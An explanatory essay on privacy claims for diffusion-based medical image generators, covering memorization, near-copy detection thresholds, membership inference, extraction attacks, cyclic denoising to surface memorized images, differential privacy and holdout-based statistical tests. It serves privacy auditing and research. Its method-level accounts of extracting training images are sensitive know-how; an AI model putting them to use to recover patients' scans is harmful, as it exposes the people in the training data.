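# Privacy claims for image generators trained on sensitive images, and what they assume about the data

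## What is promised when an image generator is called private?

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces new pictures resembling those it was trained on. Hospitals are particularly interested in such models because diagnostic software needs large numbers of labelled scans, and privacy rules limit how far hospitals may share theirs. Synthetic images seem to solve this problem, since a hospital can share the generator's pictures and keep its patients' scans to itself. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) notes that researchers often propose synthetic data as a privacy-preserving substitute for real data. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026), which introduces a research competition on synthetic medical images, gives the usual reason, that generated images can look real without belonging to any specific patient. The overview also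 warns that this privacy is conditional, because the generator learned from real patients' images and may retain information about them.

Calling an image generator "private" can mean that somebody looked for copies of its training images and found none. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, generated 38,000 synthetic chest CT slices, compared each with 400,000 real ones, and found no direct copies. The slices were also useful. A classifier trained only on synthetic slices to detect blood clots in the lung scored 0.862 on real test images, against 0.872 for one trained on real slices (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Thalhammer and colleagues call their method "privacy-aware" but say that it gives no formal guarantee. Others have been less careful. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023),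 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, pointed to commercial tools whose makers already claimed to protect privacy by using such generators.

"Private" can also mean that the training procedure satisfies a mathematical property called differential privacy (DP). *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency* (Koeken, Ziller and colleagues, 2025) calls DP the gold standard for provable guarantees, but adds that it reduces image quality, which is why many groups look for methods that reduce it less. Comparing the two meanings requires a rough understanding of how these generators work.

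### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most of the generators at issue are diffusion models, which are at bottom programs for removing noise from pictures. During training the developer takes a clean image x, picks a noise level t, draws a field of random noise z, and blends the two:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

The number a depends on the noise level. When it is close to 1, the image is almost intact, and when it is close to 0, only static remains. The network receives x′ and t and predicts z. Training adjusts the network's weights (its millions of internal numbers) to reduce the squared error, averaged over all the images and many random draws. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because given x′ and t, either can be computed from the other.

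To generate a picture, the user starts from pure random noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the sampling program removes some of that noise, and these steps repeat at lower and lower noise levels until a clean image remains. Many models also accept a label or text, such as the findings in a radiologist's report, to guide the result.

This training objective has an awkward feature. Its best possible solution is known exactly, and it is useless as a generator. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, write it as a weighted average of the training images y₁ … y_N. Given a noisy picture x at noise level σ, the ideal prediction is

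(w₁y₁ + … + w_N y_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N), with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

so that training images close to x count for more. Suppose there are just two, at distances 10 and 12 from x. When σ is 100 their weights differ by about 0.2 per cent, and the prediction is a blur halfway between them. When σ is 1 the nearer image outweighs the other by more than three billion to one, and the prediction is simply that image. As the noise level falls, then, the ideal denoiser moves from the average of the whole training set to a single member of it. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, describe each training image as pulling the noisy picture towards itself. A model that followed these pulls exactly would return its training images and nothing else, and whatever novelty real models show comes from their failure to fit the training loss perfectly.

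Image generators avoid copying their training images partly because developers stop training in time. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorized when its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of about four million weights, the pictures became good after roughly 100,000 training steps, however many faces there were. Copying began at around 300 steps per training image, so a collection of 1,000 faces leaves a safe stretch between steps 100,000 and 300,000, while a collection of 300 leaves none. Bigger networks reached both points sooner. These figures are specific to those networks and faces and should not be applied to scans, but the dependence on collection size matters for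 medicine, where collections of patients with a rare disease are small.

### The training set, the distribution and the release

In this field, "the data" can mean either the training set or the data distribution. If a hospital trains a generator on its 100,000 chest X-rays, those files are the training set. The data distribution is the population of X-rays the hospital might have taken, of all the patients it might have seen, and the training set is supposed to be a random draw from it. The developers want a model of the distribution, but they have only the training set. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) distinguishes the ideal denoiser for the population from the ideal denoiser for the training set. In practice, training can come close to the first, even though the second minimizes the training loss.

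A claim that a generator has "learned the distribution" is therefore about the population, but patients worry about the training set. The difference is greatest for unusual people. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted rare features in medical images by hand. The diffusion models either dropped a planted feature or memorized the entire image that contained it. They never placed the feature in a new image, as a model that had learned the distribution would.

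It can also be unclear which images make up the training set. Thalhammer and colleagues trained their network on slices from 934 patients, then used it to compress 200,000 labelled slices from 871 other patients into short lists of numbers. They drew new lists from narrow bell curves centred on each of these and generated the synthetic pictures from the new lists. Patients in the second group therefore shape the output even though the network never trained on their scans, and the search for copies rightly covered both groups. A privacy claim that covered only the first group would leave out the patients whose data the hospital most wanted to protect.

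For privacy, what the owner releases matters as much as the training data. The most limited release is a fixed batch of generated images, like the 38,000 CT slices, where an outsider can study only those pictures. A hosted generator reveals more, since the outsider can choose the prompts and request as many images as the service allows. Releasing the weights reveals the most, because the outsider can then control the random starting noise, run the model indefinitely, and test how well it denoises any picture.

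That last ability poses a serious privacy risk. Kaiser and Kollmann found that several standard diffusion models, at intermediate noise levels, restored noised training images more accurately than noised images from outside the training set. The gap grew with longer training and larger models, and it does not depend on any generated picture being a copy. Generators that build a picture from discrete pieces, called tokens, have a similar weakness. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker has the weights and reads off the probability the model assigns to each of the 680 tokens that encode a given scan. Someone who has only a folder of synthetic images cannot run these tests directly, so checking the folder does not show whether the weights are safe to publish.

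### Near-copies, membership inference and reconstruction

Suppose one of the 100,000 X-rays belongs to Alice, who has a pacemaker and an old rib fracture.

A *near-copy* is a generated image that falls within a set distance of a training image, according to a stated measure of similarity. Nasr and colleagues used the average pixel difference between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of the public figure Ann Graham Lotz generated by Stable Diffusion was 0.031 from a training photograph and counted as a copy. A picture of Barack Obama from the same model was more than 0.3 from every training image and did not count, although he was easily recognizable. Nasr and colleagues call their definition intentionally conservative. For Alice, a near-copy would be a synthetic X-ray in which the ribs, the heart's outline and the pacemaker's wires are all in the same positions as in hers. A synthetic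 X-ray taken from another angle, with the same pacemaker and the same fracture, might well not count as a near-copy and still identify her.

*Membership inference* is an attack that decides whether a given image was in the training set. The attacker already has Alice's X-ray, perhaps from a different clinic's files, and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. The attack works because models tend to have lower error on images they were trained on, and it can matter even if it sometimes fails. According to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, attackers reach 60 to 70 per cent accuracy against ordinary image classifiers on a standard benchmark of small photographs, where guessing would give 50.

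*Reconstruction* is an attack that recovers a training image, or a close approximation, from the model or its output. The attacker starts without Alice's X-ray and obtains it, or a copy close enough to read a diagnosis from. Nasr and colleagues use narrower terms, calling the attack "extraction" when the attacker recovers a whole image and "reconstruction" when the attacker already has part of it and fills in the rest. In either case, the attacker must find out which of many generated images show real people. Unlike the hospital, an outsider cannot do this by comparing every output with the hospital's files.

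Nasr and colleagues rank membership inference as the weakest of these attacks and call it a mild breach. That seems right for holiday photographs, but membership in a medical collection can be more revealing. If a hospital built its collection from patients in an HIV clinic, an attacker who already has Alice's X-ray and correctly guesses that it is in the collection learns her HIV status, which the X-ray itself may not show. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* makes the general point that membership reveals whatever all the records have in common. The records in most medical collections have something in common, because researchers assemble them to study a condition. One of the two collections in the Munich study consists of scans that doctors ordered under a protocol for suspected lung clots.

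A well-known precedent comes from genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture even when that person had supplied less than 0.1 per cent of it. Their aim was forensic, but genetic studies routinely published averages for groups of patients with a disease, and the same method could reveal whether a person was in the group even though the averages contained no individual records. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to such averages from the studies they fund.

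### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares a model trained with Alice's record to one trained on the same data without it. Mireshghallah's *Differential Privacy* defines a leak about her as anything one could infer from the first model but not the second. Suppose a clinical trial shows that smoking causes cancer. Alice, a smoker, may be unhappy with the news, but the trial would have shown it without her, so it leaks nothing about her, whereas revealing that she has cancer would be a leak.

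The formal version compares *neighbouring datasets*, meaning two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Let M be the training algorithm, with all its random choices, and let its output be the finished weights. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy means that, for any two training sets that differ in one record, the probability of any outcome with one set is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus a small allowance δ. The bound holds in both directions. The multiplier e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so a patient learns very little from a claim of "differential privacy" without the value of ε.

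The outcome can be the one the hospital fears, a near-copy of Alice's X-ray. If a generator trained without her X-ray would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a near-copy, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000001, a generator trained with it has a chance of at most about one in ten million. The same limit applies to a successful membership attack or any other use of the weights, including future ones, because no computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original scans again. The guarantee therefore covers the weights and every image made with them. The usual way to obtain it is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence during training and adds random noise.

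The privacy promised depends largely on what counts as one record. Mireshghallah asks whether the record in a group photograph is the whole image or each face in it. A hospital usually has to choose between treating each image or each patient as the record, and a patient may have dozens of images.

The allowance δ deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In *Almost differential privacy*, the researcher who blogs as Ted gives the extreme example of an algorithm that returns the entire database with probability δ and the number 42 otherwise. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014) describes a less extreme algorithm that publishes each record independently with probability δ. With 100,000 X-rays and δ = 1/100,000, that algorithm publishes one patient's X-ray on average and has about a 63 per cent chance of publishing at least one. If δ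 is a hundred times smaller, the chance drops to about 1 per cent.

This is why δ has to be far below one over the number of records. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that δ should be no larger than 1/N, and Ted asks for something significantly smaller. The stricter advice is better because, at 1/N, the definition still allows an algorithm that reveals somebody's record more often than not. The noise in DP-SGD does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but readers of a privacy claim cannot learn that from δ alone, and they often have nothing else to go on.

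A *memorization metric* is any score that measures copying by comparison with the training images. It is computed from one finished model, or one batch of its pictures, and one training set. The inequality above instead constrains an algorithm, over every pair of neighbouring datasets and every outcome, including models the hospital never trained and patients it never saw. The result of the Munich search could have depended heavily on a given patient's scans or not at all, and we can't tell which from the result. This leaves open how much a finding about one model's pictures can establish for one person in the training set, and what would have to be true of the data for it to establish more.

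## How are near-copies measured, and what does a clean result show?

To find near-copies, a program compares each generated image with every training image and keeps the most similar one (its "nearest neighbour"). If the similarity passes a chosen threshold, the program reports a near-copy. The Munich search covered about 15 billion pairs, which computers can handle. Choosing the similarity measure and the threshold is harder, because two reasonable choices can give opposite answers about the same image.

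### Pixel distance

The simplest measure is the pixel difference that Nasr and colleagues used. For images a and b with d pixel values, it is

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Identical images are at distance 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" calls a training image x *extractable* if some efficient procedure that has access to the model, but is not given x, produces an image within distance δ of x. For Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, the paper sets δ at 0.15.

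"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023) is still the usual reference point. Stable Diffusion had trained on 160 million captioned images, and Carlini and colleagues expected it to copy the ones it had seen most often. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 nearly coincided. Plain grey backgrounds made many unrelated pictures look close, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and counted only the distance between the worst-matching pair of corresponding tiles. They then compared the suspicious pictures with the training images.

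"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports recovering 94 training images from Stable Diffusion by the 0.15 definition, and 109 when near-copies recognized by eye were included. Most (58 per cent) were photographs of a recognizable person. That is a low rate for 350,000 captions chosen to produce copies, but the rate varied a lot between models. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced the training image for 23 of 1,000 captions. It also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, all three of which appeared there only once. The same test on 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training set found no copies.

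"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" found pixel distance alone unreliable for detecting copies from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. The researchers trained 16 models, each on a random half of the collection, and generated about a million pictures. Even with a strict distance threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another whether or not a model has copied anything. The researchers therefore divided each picture's distance to its nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest, so that a lower score is more suspicious. A picture of the sky that is 0.06 from its nearest neighbour, and about as far from the other 49, scores 2. A picture that is 0.07 from one training image and 0.2 from the rest scores about 0.7, so it is much more suspicious even though its nearest neighbour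 is further away. This relative measure identified copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5 per cent of the collection.

Chest X-rays, like photographs of blue skies, look much alike because they all show the same organs in roughly the same place. A generated X-ray is therefore normally a small distance from some training image, even when it isn't a copy, and a fixed distance threshold taken from another field is of little use for detecting copies.

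Later work has mostly examined what causes memorization. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) summarizes studies that attribute it to very specific captions, small training sets and uninformative labels. The last two are common in medicine.

### Embeddings and their thresholds

Pixel distance can also miss obvious copies. If a generator reproduces Alice's X-ray rotated by a few degrees, most of the pixels change and the distance may be large. Many researchers therefore compare *embeddings*. A neural network converts each image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and a program measures how closely two lists point in the same direction (the cosine similarity, which is 1 when they match exactly). SSCD, the most common network for this purpose, learned to recognize a picture after heavy editing. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network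 whose embeddings mostly reflect what a picture shows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write the SSCD score of a generated image x̂ as

SSCD(x̂) = max cos(E(x̂), E(xᵢ)), taken over all training images xᵢ

where E is the embedding. They give 0.5 as the common threshold for a copy. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses 0.7. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), a study of synthetic embryo pictures, uses 0.85, so a picture that scores 0.8 is a copy by two of these standards and original by the third. The embryo researchers had a good reason for the higher figure, since all embryos look alike and the 0.6 of some earlier studies came from varied photographs. But they settled on it partly by looking at their own generated images, and a hospital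 that did the same could easily, without meaning to, choose a threshold that its model passes.

Different measures also give different answers about which training image is nearest. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) ran several on one generated picture. One gave more weight to similar colours and textures, another to matching shapes, and a third to local brightness and contrast, and each returned a different training image as the best match. A score for the whole picture can miss partial copying. Chen and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces only the foreground or background of a training image, and they measure distance only within the copied region.

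SSCD was trained on ordinary photographs, so in medical images it may overlook the small anatomical details that distinguish one patient from another. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* proposes a network trained on brain MRI instead. Its embeddings approximate a standard pixel-based measure of structural similarity, but they still work when the two images are misaligned. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed copies and false alarms, was on average 33 percentage points higher than those of existing measures on well-aligned images and 46 points higher on distorted ones. The tests covered only two-dimensional slices of the brain.

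*Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* compares synthetic anatomical maps with their closest real counterparts and concludes that the model had not memorized any of the real maps. The same passage calls the criteria for this conclusion "subjective and non-standardised" and reports that the synthetic tumours were closer to real ones than the healthy anatomy was.

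### Copies of patients' scans

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four collections: 904 knee MRI scans, 1,000 brain MRI scans, 242 small CT volumes around coronary artery plaques, and 10,000 chest X-rays. All but the X-rays were three-dimensional. Each model then generated as many images as it had trained on. For each collection, the team trained an embedding network to recognize a scan after flips, small rotations and changes of contrast.

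One study set its threshold for memorization using real scans kept out of training. For each training scan, the researchers found the most similar held-out scan, then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those similarities. A training scan counted as memorized if its similarity to any synthetic scan exceeded the threshold. Averaged over seven models, 37.2 per cent of training scans were memorized and 68.7 per cent of synthetic scans were copies. For the worst model, trained on CT blocks, 91.7 per cent of synthetic scans were copies.

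These figures depend on the detector, which Dar and colleagues tested in several ways. A person labelled 100 pairs of images for each of six models. The detector found between 81 and 100 per cent of the copies the person had identified, and cleared 86 to 95 per cent of the images the person considered new. Two radiologists then graded 25 of the flagged brain scans. One called none of them an exact copy and the other called 12 exact, although both agreed that at least 22 were copies apart from small structural differences. A threshold seems unlikely to settle what counts as an exact copy when radiologists disagree this much.

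The detector also falsely flagged X-rays that the model had never trained on as memorized. It flagged 3.8 per cent of them when the researchers compared them with 5,000 synthetic images, 5.9 per cent with 10,000, and 9.5 per cent with 20,000. The rate rose because a larger set is more likely to contain a chance resemblance. The 32.6 per cent for the X-ray training set is far too high for false alarms to explain. But when the researchers trained the model on randomly flipped and slightly rotated X-rays, the figure fell to 5.6 per cent. That is about the false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell from it whether any copying remains. The flagged images were still similar to real patients' X-rays, though some lacked details such as a wire.

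Reporting only the percentage of images memorized can also mislead, because the percentage can fall while the number rises. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray collection from 5,000 to 20,000 and trained for the same number of passes over each image, the memorized share fell from more than half to about 18 per cent, but the number of memorized X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

A chest X-ray study suggests that the text accompanying the scans can contribute. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, examined RadEdit, a generator whose training data included MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. The collection's curators had replaced names and other identifying details in the reports with a row of underscores. For each report, Dutt measured how much the text changed the model's prediction of the noise:

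d = average over all steps t of ‖ε(x_t, report) − ε(x_t, no text)‖

where ε is the predicted noise and x_t the partly cleaned picture. A large d means that the text largely decides the picture, whatever the starting noise. Among the top 1 per cent of reports by this score, the row of underscores contributed more than any other word. It occurs in 21,373 different reports, and Dutt suggests that it works as a key that retrieves particular images. Removing it hardly helped. Fifty pictures from the same report were on average 0.38 apart before Dutt deleted the underscores or replaced them with random words or numbers, and between 0.42 and 0.45 apart afterwards.

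Dutt's evidence of copying is weaker than that of Dar and colleagues, because Dutt defined the top 1 per cent as memorized and did not compare the generated pictures with the training images. A model that copies will produce nearly the same picture whatever its starting noise, but a detailed report might also constrain a picture quite tightly without any copying. The study does give curators an easy precaution, which is to vary the markers they use to hide names.

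### What the detectors miss

If a search finds no copies, the strength of that result depends on how many the detector would have caught. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) measured this in *LCMem* for 26 existing methods and one of their own, also called LCMem. They used real images of faces, chests and skin lesions, and tested how often each detector caught three things: a copy degraded by, for example, blur, noise or rotation; a different image of the same person; and a different image of the same person that was also degraded. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly reject 5 per cent of new images. The table gives the percentage that each of six methods caught, averaged over five collections.

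| Method | Degraded copy | Different image of the same person | Different image, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (pixel-based structural similarity) | 40.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| pHash (a short code for an image's coarse pattern) | 56.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SSCD | 48.7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| DINOv2 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ArcFace (best version, trained to recognize people) | 43.0 | 44.4 | 6.3 |
| LCMem | 69.6 | 43.3 | 20.6 |

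SSCD, the standard tool, missed half of the degraded copies, although it ranks a degraded copy as a closer match than an unrelated image 99.6 per cent of the time. A real search compares each picture with perhaps 100,000 others, and the threshold has to be above the best chance match among all of them, so many true copies fall below it. The false alarms of Dar and colleagues have the same cause.

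The second column matters more for Alice because it covers the synthetic X-ray that shows her chest from another angle. An SSCD search would probably not flag that picture.

These tests used real images with artificial damage, so detectors may do better or worse on the flaws that generators introduce. A stricter threshold also catches more copies, but it rejects more new images. When LCMem rejected 90 per cent of new images, it caught more than 92 per cent of degraded copies in four of the five collections, but the hospital would need to generate ten times as many pictures as it kept. Dombrowski and colleagues say that even then a filter reduces the risk of a leak without removing it.

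### Zero copies in 10,000 images

Suppose now that the detector is perfect. A hospital generates 10,000 X-rays, finds no near-copies, and releases a million more from the same model. Let p be the chance that any one generated image is a near-copy. If the images are independent, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 10,000 and p = 3/10,000, the chance of a clean sample is about 5 per cent. A higher p would make a clean sample even less likely, so the search gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3 in 10,000. In general, the bound after a clean sample is about 3/n. A million images could therefore contain up to about 300 near-copies without contradicting the hospital's result. The true number may well be zero, but the search doesn't establish that. It also doesn't show whose images would be copied, so all 300 near-copies could be of Alice.

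The bound falls slowly as the sample grows. A clean sample of 38,000, the size of the Munich batch, still allows about 80 copies per million. A clean sample of 50, the number the embryo researchers checked for each model and setting, would allow almost 60,000 per million. To bring the bound down to one per million, the hospital would have to search three million images and find no copies. It can avoid the problem by releasing only images it has searched, as the Munich group could, but not if it releases the model.

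If the detector catches only a share s of the copies, the bound rises to 3/(n·s). SSCD caught 48.7 per cent of degraded copies, so the 300 becomes about 600. It caught 2.8 per cent of new images of real patients, so if the hospital also wants to exclude those, the 300 becomes more than 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital drew its sample in the same way as later users will. A test with planted features shows why this matters. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) introduced the test in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, and *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* extends it to generators guided by text. The researchers planted the same small feature in 20 X-rays with unusual reports. When they generated pictures from those reports, 195 contained the feature, and 180 of these were copies of training images. They then planted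 a feature in 20 X-rays that shared a common report. None of the 500 pictures they generated from that report contained the feature. A hospital that tested its model only with common reports could therefore get a clean result from a model that often copies training images when given unusual ones.

The same audit tried to measure both what a model copied and what it could copy. The researchers marked one chest X-ray, trained models on sets of 875 to 28,007 X-rays that included it, and generated 30,000 images from each model without text prompts. They also added noise to the marked X-ray, had each model remove the noise, and checked whether the result was the original. The score t′ records how much noise they could add, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the model returned a different image.

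| X-rays in the training set | Copies of the marked X-ray in 30,000 pictures | t′ |
|---|---|---|
| 875 | 47 | 0.75 |
| 1,750 | 5 | 0.86 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7,001 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 14,003 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 28,007 | 0 | 0.60 |

The model trained on 7,001 X-rays produced no copies, but it restored the marked X-ray from almost as much noise as the model that had produced 47 copies. The researchers conclude that it could still copy. The score is a rough guide, since it was highest for a model that produced only five copies, and a good denoiser can also restore an unfamiliar image if enough of it is still visible. The researchers also warn that a low score does not rule out memorization.

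The zeros at the bottom of the table also offer limited reassurance. A model that only returned its 28,007 training images at random would still have about a one-in-three chance of never returning a particular image in 30,000 attempts. Larger training sets require more generated images to learn anything about one patient. The audit tracked a single X-ray because checking every patient this way would have required too many resources.

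Some memorized images hardly ever appear in ordinary samples. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) added noise to a picture, had Stable Diffusion remove it without a prompt, and repeated this for up to 10,000 cycles. The picture changed from cycle to cycle and then settled. In one run, it became a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found near-duplicates of the room on shopping sites, and earlier researchers had traced the same scene to duplicated training images. Anyone with the model's weights can do this without the training set or captions, and the bound of 3 in 10,000 does not apply to images found this way.

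## Can copying be detected without assuming anything about the distribution?

The distance between two images means little unless we know how far apart unrelated images of the same kind usually are, as the matching blue skies in CIFAR-10 showed. *SolidMark* (2025) points out that memorization in diffusion models has no precise mathematical definition, and that researchers instead measure how similar a generated image is to the training set. Dar and colleagues used held-out scans as their reference, and any sensible measure of copying needs some such link to the data distribution. The difficulty is how much one has to know about it.

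### Comparing with a holdout set

Researchers who generate synthetic tables, such as patient records with one row per person, measure the *distance to closest record* (DCR), the distance from a synthetic record to the most similar training record. Platzer and Reutterer (2021) argue in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* that even a distance of zero does not by itself prove copying, because real datasets contain duplicates and a faithful synthetic dataset should therefore contain some exact matches too. They also warn against deleting the matches. If a plausible record never appears in a very large synthetic batch, an outsider can infer that a filter removed it because it was in the training set.

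Platzer and Reutterer recommend a holdout set. The data owner splits the records at random into two equal halves, trains on one, and checks whether each synthetic record's nearest real record is in the training half or the holdout half. If about 50 per cent are nearer to the training half, the synthetic records are no closer overall to the training records than to the holdout records. Platzer and Reutterer tried this with seven generators on four public tables, and for every generator except synthpop, the synthetic records were about as close to the holdout half as to the training half.

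The share is an average, so it can hide a small amount of copying. Suppose a hospital generates 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 are near-copies and the rest are equally likely to be closer to either half. The expected share is 50.5 per cent. Chance alone typically moves the share by about half a percentage point, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect copying. *Data Plagiarism Index* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2024) makes the general point that passing such a test shows only that the test found no evidence of a problem.

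Many researchers use DCR without a holdout set and report its mean or 5th percentile. Du and Li (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*, object that this averages over people when privacy has to hold for each of them, and that it penalizes harmless closeness. If the real data form two tight clusters, a good generator will produce points very close to real ones even if no single record has influenced it much. A holdout set addresses the second objection, because the held-out records are in the same clusters, but not the first.

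### The three-sample test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned the holdout comparison into a statistical test. It uses the training set T, n fresh real images and m generated images. For each fresh or generated image, the auditor computes the distance to the nearest training image. U is the number of pairs, one generated image and one fresh image, in which the generated image is further from the training set. If the model matches the distribution, U should be about half of all mn pairs. The score is

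Z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1) / 12 )

A strongly negative Z suggests copying, and a strongly positive Z suggests that the model fits badly. For example, with 1,000 images of each kind, Z is about −3.9 if the generated image is further away in 45 per cent of pairs.

The test can detect copying that ordinary quality scores miss. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) compares two artificial generators, one that outputs points very near its training points and one that generalizes. The Fréchet distance, a standard quality score, was almost the same for both, at 0.11 and 0.10, while Z was −3.74 for the copier and −0.04 for the other.

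A model can copy in one region and fit badly in another, and the two effects can cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into groups of similar ones, compute Z in each group, and average the results. They tested BigGAN, a generator of photographs, on coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. The average stayed well below zero until they set the generator to nearly its maximum variety. But they had only 50 fresh real images for each subject, which limited them to three groups per subject. A hospital with few patients who share a condition would have the same problem.

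The test also gives false alarms. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) describes a generator that outputs only the centre of each cluster in the data. It copies nothing, but the grouped version of the test gave it a score of −16.14 because the centre of a cluster is close to every real point in it, including the training points. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show that a model can fail even without having seen the training set. They drew real data from a bell curve in ten dimensions and generated points from a slightly narrower bell curve with the same centre, and Z was −9.8.

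Majhi and Bagchi's solution is to shuffle the labels. The auditor pools the training and held-out images, deals them at random into two new sets of the same sizes, and recomputes the score, repeating this perhaps 199 times. If the model has no preference for its training images, the real split should look like any of the shuffled ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real split) / (1 + number of shuffles)

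For the narrow bell curve p was 0.91, so the alarm disappeared.

The limit on false alarms holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as the training and held-out images are a random split of one pool. A hospital can make this split before training, but nobody can make it afterwards for a model like Stable Diffusion, whose developers kept no held-out set. The hospital should also split by patient, as *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* did for its copy search. If a patient has scans in both sets, a copy of a training scan may be almost as close to the held-out ones, which would make the comparison understate the copying.

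Majhi and Bagchi compared several scores on 29 generators trained on small photographs. Four of the generators copied heavily, 24 copied essentially nothing, and they set one aside as marginal. All the scores flagged the four that copied heavily. Among the 24, Meehan and colleagues' original test flagged ten, Platzer and Reutterer's share with shuffling flagged seven, and a simple count of near-copies with shuffling flagged none. Those seven models did favour their training images without reproducing them, so flagging them was not really an error. This may matter for privacy, because membership inference exploits this kind of tendency.

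The count worked because Majhi and Bagchi set its threshold at a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images, so its scale depended on the distribution. Shuffling limits false alarms but does not ensure that the test will find copying. The marginal model produced 24 near-copies among 500 pictures, but the score that Majhi and Bagchi recommend gave p = 0.055, so it did not detect copying at the usual 5 per cent level.

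### Copying defined one image at a time

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, define copying separately for each training image. Let p be the data distribution and q the distribution of the model's output. A ball B around a training image x contains every possible image within some distance of x. A generated image x′ is a copy of x if there is a ball centred on x that contains x′ and satisfies

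q(B) ≥ λ · p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

Here p(B) is the share of the population's images that fall in the ball, and q(B) is the share of the model's output that does. The auditor chooses λ > 1, which sets how heavily the model must overproduce images near x to count as copying. The auditor also chooses γ, which keeps the ball small so that a model doesn't count as copying Alice's X-ray merely because it produces many chest X-rays. Suppose one in a million X-rays in the population falls in a small ball around Alice's. With λ = 20, the model counts as copying her X-ray if at least one in 50,000 of its images falls in that ball.

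The *data-copy rate* is the share of generated images that are copies of some training image. A model that returns its n training images at random scores 1. It puts at least 1/n of its output in any ball B around a training image. If p is continuous, with no single image having a positive probability, p(B) shrinks towards zero with the ball, so q(B)/p(B) eventually exceeds any λ. A perfect model scores 0, because q(B) equals p(B) for every ball and λ is greater than 1.

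The score of 0 does not rule out copying, since a perfect model reproduces whatever is in the distribution. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copying that results from overfitting from copying that results from the data themselves. It proves that if exact duplicates have a positive chance of appearing in a random draw, the distribution must put positive probability on the duplicated image, and a perfect model will generate that image with the same probability. If a hospital's archive contains 40 nearly identical scans of Alice and the auditor treats the archive as the distribution, a model that often generates Alice's scan may score 0.

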